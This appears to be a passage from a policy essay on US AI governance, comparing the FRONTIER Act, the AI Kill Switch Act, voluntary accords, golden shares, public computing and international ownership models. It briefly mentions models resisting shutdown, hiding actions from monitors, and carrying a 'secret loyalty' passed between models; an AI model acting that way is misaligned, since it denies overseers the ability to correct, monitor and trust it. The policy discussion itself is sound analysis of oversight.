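In one respect, the FRONTIER Act would protect a company less well than Anthropic was protected in its dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures within four weeks. Under the bill, courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that accepted the law but believed the secretary was punishing it for its opinions might not fit this exception, and could lose 45 days of business before a judge heard its case.

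The bill's strongest limit on the government is a clause making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other order made on that ground. But because the clause depends on the government's reason, an administration that restricted a model to protect trade secrets, or to keep it from a foreign rival, could argue that the clause did not apply.

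The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so neither the auditors nor the suspension power would address an army that used a model in a lawful but terrible way. The bill checks companies and improvised orders against them, but it does little to restrain the government's own use of AI.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. State attorneys general could, however, ask to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules. That would let dozens of elected officials outside the administration see the evidence. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would halt the states' lawsuits, so a federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could file a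 weak case and leave the states waiting.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Building models this way is how a company could most easily gain a large lead, or pass a secret loyalty from one model to the next, without outsiders noticing.

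Supporters want other changes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. That would prevent more accidents, but it would also give officials many more occasions to pressure companies. Bullock wants protection for employees who reveal serious dangers when no law has been broken. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no protection for whistleblowers, although an employee may be the first to suspect that someone has tampered with a model.

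### A kill switch in one department

On the same day, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to be able to slow, restrict or shut down that system. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

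The secretary would not share authority with the two other officials, who would be consulted but could not block the order. A company could ask the same secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and silence for five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit. The request would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

Lieu presents the bill as an answer to the improvisation in June, but it might not have authorised the Fable order. The secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside a test. Examples include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors, or killing at least ten people by doing something its developer and operator did not intend. The government's complaint about Fable, however, was that its safeguards might fail in future. The definition also barely covers people's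 misuse of a model that is working properly.

After an incident, the secretary could have particular users cut off. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account the secretary identifies as posing a risk of another incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. The response must be proportionate to the incident, but the department that runs immigration enforcement would still gain power over individual users' access, and a judge would rule only afterwards. Removing the account-suspension provision would leave the secretary's other emergency powers intact.

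Neither bill could remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Both leave the government free to run its own systems, so the people they can most effectively cut off from AI are the customers of large American companies.

### Voluntary promises

Some companies have offered to open themselves to outsiders without a law requiring it. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 12 September Amodei also called for a slower pace of AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

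An embedded evaluator could see a model during training, when a secret loyalty is easier to find, and could talk to the staff who built it. But the company decides whom to admit and what they may publish, and it can withdraw their access. Access alone would not let evaluators stop anything, but they would be more useful if someone other than the company paid them and they could take their concerns to a court or legislature without its permission.

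President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would name the person to oversee it.

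The accord could improve a careless company's habits. It offers little protection against a determined chief executive, who can break its promises because no court will enforce them. It offers none against a president, who is supposed to oversee the companies but accepts no limits on his own use of their models. A voluntary arrangement also suits a government that prefers to pressure companies privately. An official can hint that a company's next contract depends on its cooperation, and the company may have no written order to challenge.

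### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions, however small the holder's financial stake. Kim mentions proposals for governments to hold such shares in AI companies and use them when public safety is at risk. Private managers would keep building and selling models, and the state could block certain decisions without running the company.

The US government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, a special stake whose powers the company's charter assigns to Donald Trump by name while he is president. His administration used it to keep an unprofitable plant open, turning a veto intended for national security into a way to influence ordinary business decisions. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance owns China's most popular video app, so the seat is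 clearly useful to a government that censors the internet.

European law has a better version of the golden share. In June 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down French and Portuguese arrangements that gave ministers broad discretion over privatised companies, but on the same day it upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. The Belgian government could object to a company's decision only after it was made, within strict deadlines and on stated grounds, and the company could challenge the objection in court. A government holding an AI golden share with those limits could block the sale of a model's weights to a hostile state, but could do little to change a chatbot's answers to voters about a minister.

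### Public computing

With public computing, universities and small companies could train AI models or audit those of the large developers. Kim describes proposals, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, for more public management of computing capacity, electricity and data, along with models for nuclear fusion, code-breaking and defence. Unlike full nationalisation, these proposals would leave the private companies in place as rivals.

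The benefits depend on who allocates computing time. A government that dislikes a researcher's findings could give her time to somebody else. A president can also disable a public body without abolishing it. In spring 2025 President Trump dismissed two of the TVA's directors, including the chair, and left the board without the quorum it needed for major decisions. Several public computing centres, some owned by states or universities, would be harder to disable than a single national one. But each would have less computing power, and training a frontier model requires a great deal of it in one place.

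Some of the uses on Kim's list would strengthen the state directly. A public laboratory that works on code-breaking, for example, gives intelligence agencies a new tool, while one that works on fusion adds to knowledge. The two kinds of work should not share a budget and a director merely because both need chips.

### Owners around the world

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people and institutions worldwide could buy shares in them. Governments would set safety rules, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and investors would be protected against expropriation. States could add any international agreements they managed to reach. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but more practical than a new international organisation,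 especially if AGI arrives soon.

Wide ownership could reduce the danger of conflict. If savers in India, Brazil and China owned part of the leading company, their governments would have a stake in its success and less reason to sabotage it. But votes would depend on how many shares people owned, so somebody with no savings would have no say. Many technology companies also give their founders special voting shares, which let outsiders share the profits but not the control.

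Protection against expropriation would help a company refuse a president who wanted to take over its models, but it might also make it harder for a legitimate government to restrain a company that had become dangerous. Investors would need protection against the theft of their property without gaining a right to compensation for every safety rule.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the example of Intelsat, an organization that governments owned jointly. Founded in 1964, Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think it is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. In their view, Intelsat shows that the United States can share a strategic technology with its allies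 and do better than it would alone.

Intelsat's voting rules let the United States block important decisions but not pass them alone. Comsat, a private company that represented the United States, began with 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions required 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 per cent in total.

Permanent rules, in force from 1973, capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent. A substantive decision needed approval either from at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or from all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting shares. A member with 40 per cent could block the first kind of majority by itself, since the others had only 60 per cent, but it needed three allies to block the second. The rules thus prevented the largest investor from dominating without giving every small investor a veto.

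If an AGI project adopted the same rules as Intelsat, a country that hosted its data centres could seize them and keep using the models alone. Intelsat mostly avoided this problem because its members needed one another to make a telephone network useful. For their votes to count in a crisis, the AGI project's partners would need hardware on their own territory, or control over something the host could not quickly replace. The project would also reduce the number of rival developers, and with it the protection that several separate projects might offer.

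### Strong enough to stop a company

| Design | Who builds | Who may use | Who can stop it | If the government turns bad | If the company turns bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private companies | Their customers and the companies themselves | Commerce secretary, for renewable periods | Courts can overturn a final order, but government use continues | Auditors may find the problem, and the secretary can suspend the model |
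| AI Kill Switch Act | Private companies | Their customers and the companies themselves | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | Court review comes after the shutdown | A shutdown is possible if the AI malfunctions |
| Accord and embedded evaluators | Private companies | Their customers and the companies themselves | The company | No legal protection | Evaluators may notice but cannot intervene |
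| Golden share | Private companies | Their customers and the companies themselves | The shareholder, on certain decisions | The veto becomes a means of pressure | The veto blocks some abuses |
| Public computing | Public bodies and the researchers they admit | Whoever the public body chooses | The public body | Officials can redirect or withhold the machines | People have an alternative supplier |
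| Open Global Investment | Companies with owners in many countries | Customers worldwide | Directors and the host country's regulators | Investors can object, but the host can seize the hardware | Shareholders may replace the directors |
| Intelsat-style project | One international body | Members and their customers | Members, by weighted vote | Partners can outvote the host unless it seizes the hardware | Member states can replace the managers |

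Any body in the table that could reliably stop a company would also be worth capturing, both for the company and for a president who wanted to use it against the company's rivals or his own critics. The Commerce Department, which would run the FRONTIER Act's system, has already attracted suspicion. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that its agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family affected his decisions.

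Weakening the body would protect against its capture but leave the company unchecked. It would be better to limit what a captor could do with it. A power only to halt a model is less dangerous than a power to command one, but a selective halt can have almost the same effect. An official who suspends a model for everyone except his allies gives them exclusive access to it. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders aimed at "particular persons or categories of persons", which could be used to cut off a terrorist group or an opposition party. Congress could require a judge's approval for any order that singled out users, while letting the secretary halt a model for everyone without it.

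Expiry dates help for the same reason, since anyone who has captured an institution must publicly renew its powers to keep abusing them. It also helps if different people appoint the auditor, the official who orders a halt and the judge who reviews the order. Requiring more people's approval adds little protection when one person can capture them all, as the arithmetic of joint authority showed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor and the official who orders a halt would both depend on the commerce secretary.

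### Two theories of balance

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, tries to explain what a healthy balance between state and society would look like. It builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only if the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. If either outgrows the other, the country leaves the corridor.

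Justin Bullock and his co-authors argue that AGI could upset the balance of power between state and society in two ways. In the first, AGI gives officials far more power to watch and control people, creating a "despotic Leviathan". In the second, private groups gain such abilities so quickly that the state can no longer govern them, and its authority collapses into an "absent Leviathan". They trace both dangers through individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens influence government. For example, AI that examines every tax return makes the state stronger, and the balance holds only if taxpayers, courts and journalists gain an equal ability to challenge its conclusions.

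This theory explains why a state that cannot stop a powerful company needs more authority, while one that has already overwhelmed its courts needs less. But there is no agreement on how wide the corridor is. Supporters of the Fable order could argue that the state was too weak, and critics that it was already too strong, without disagreeing about the theory.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that AI now makes decisions and coordinates activity on a scale that once required institutions, but does not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. The paper traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic power, power over knowledge, power over public narratives, recognised authority and physical force.

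The state, companies and the public can each check the others. Voters can remove a government. The government can regulate companies, and companies can lobby it or control the cloud computers it relies on. People can refuse to adopt an AI system, and the state can ban it or shut it down. AI can upset these relationships by working faster than anyone can respond. The paper gives the example of a British welfare system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no useful way to object, because the staff they spoke to relied on the same opaque output.

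*The Digital Gorilla* proposes a mixture of central and local institutions in the tradition of Madison. Communities could veto an AI system after an impact assessment, and national bodies could demand evidence. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences, might be off limits to AI. Emergency uses would end automatically unless somebody reauthorised them. A society could shift authority to central institutions during a dangerous period and return it afterwards.

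The last idea is the most useful and the hardest to carry out. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, and whoever holds central authority will have a say in deciding when the danger has passed. An automatic expiry date, like the ones in the FRONTIER Act, means that an official who wants to keep the power has to justify keeping it. The paper's proposals apply only to liberal democracies with market economies, and it does not settle who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm.

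Treating AI as a separate actor helps explain failures that no one person intended, such as the welfare case. But it could make it harder to see whom to restrain when a president gives an illegal order to an obedient model, because the model's influence is then the president's.

### The Congress of January 2027

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven related measures had passed the House Science Committee but had not reached a full House vote. The FRONTIER Act was before a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends must start again in January.

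Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their House majority could pass Trahan's new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills need. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted. Losing Obernolte's support could therefore matter more in the Senate or in a veto override than in the initial House vote.

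Auditing may have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. A power to halt models is more contentious, though some senior Republicans may accept a version of it. WLRN reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, to revive an AI safety bill from 2023. Drafts would reportedly make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would probably need a different president and many more votes.

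Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials and company executives, and they have promised inquiries into chip exports, AI safety incidents and federal surveillance. They could demand the evidence behind the Fable order and ask how the White House chooses early users. An administration can resist a subpoena for months in court, but companies usually have less reason to fight one.

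The new majority has not settled who will do this work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has taken no public position on that idea. A joint committee could hire its own technical staff and compare what companies tell each house.

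States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A state can investigate a developer, limit how its own police use AI and set rules for AI companies that operate there, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from using a model. Trahan's original bill would have blocked some of those state rules, but her rewrite would let a state keep the stricter ones.
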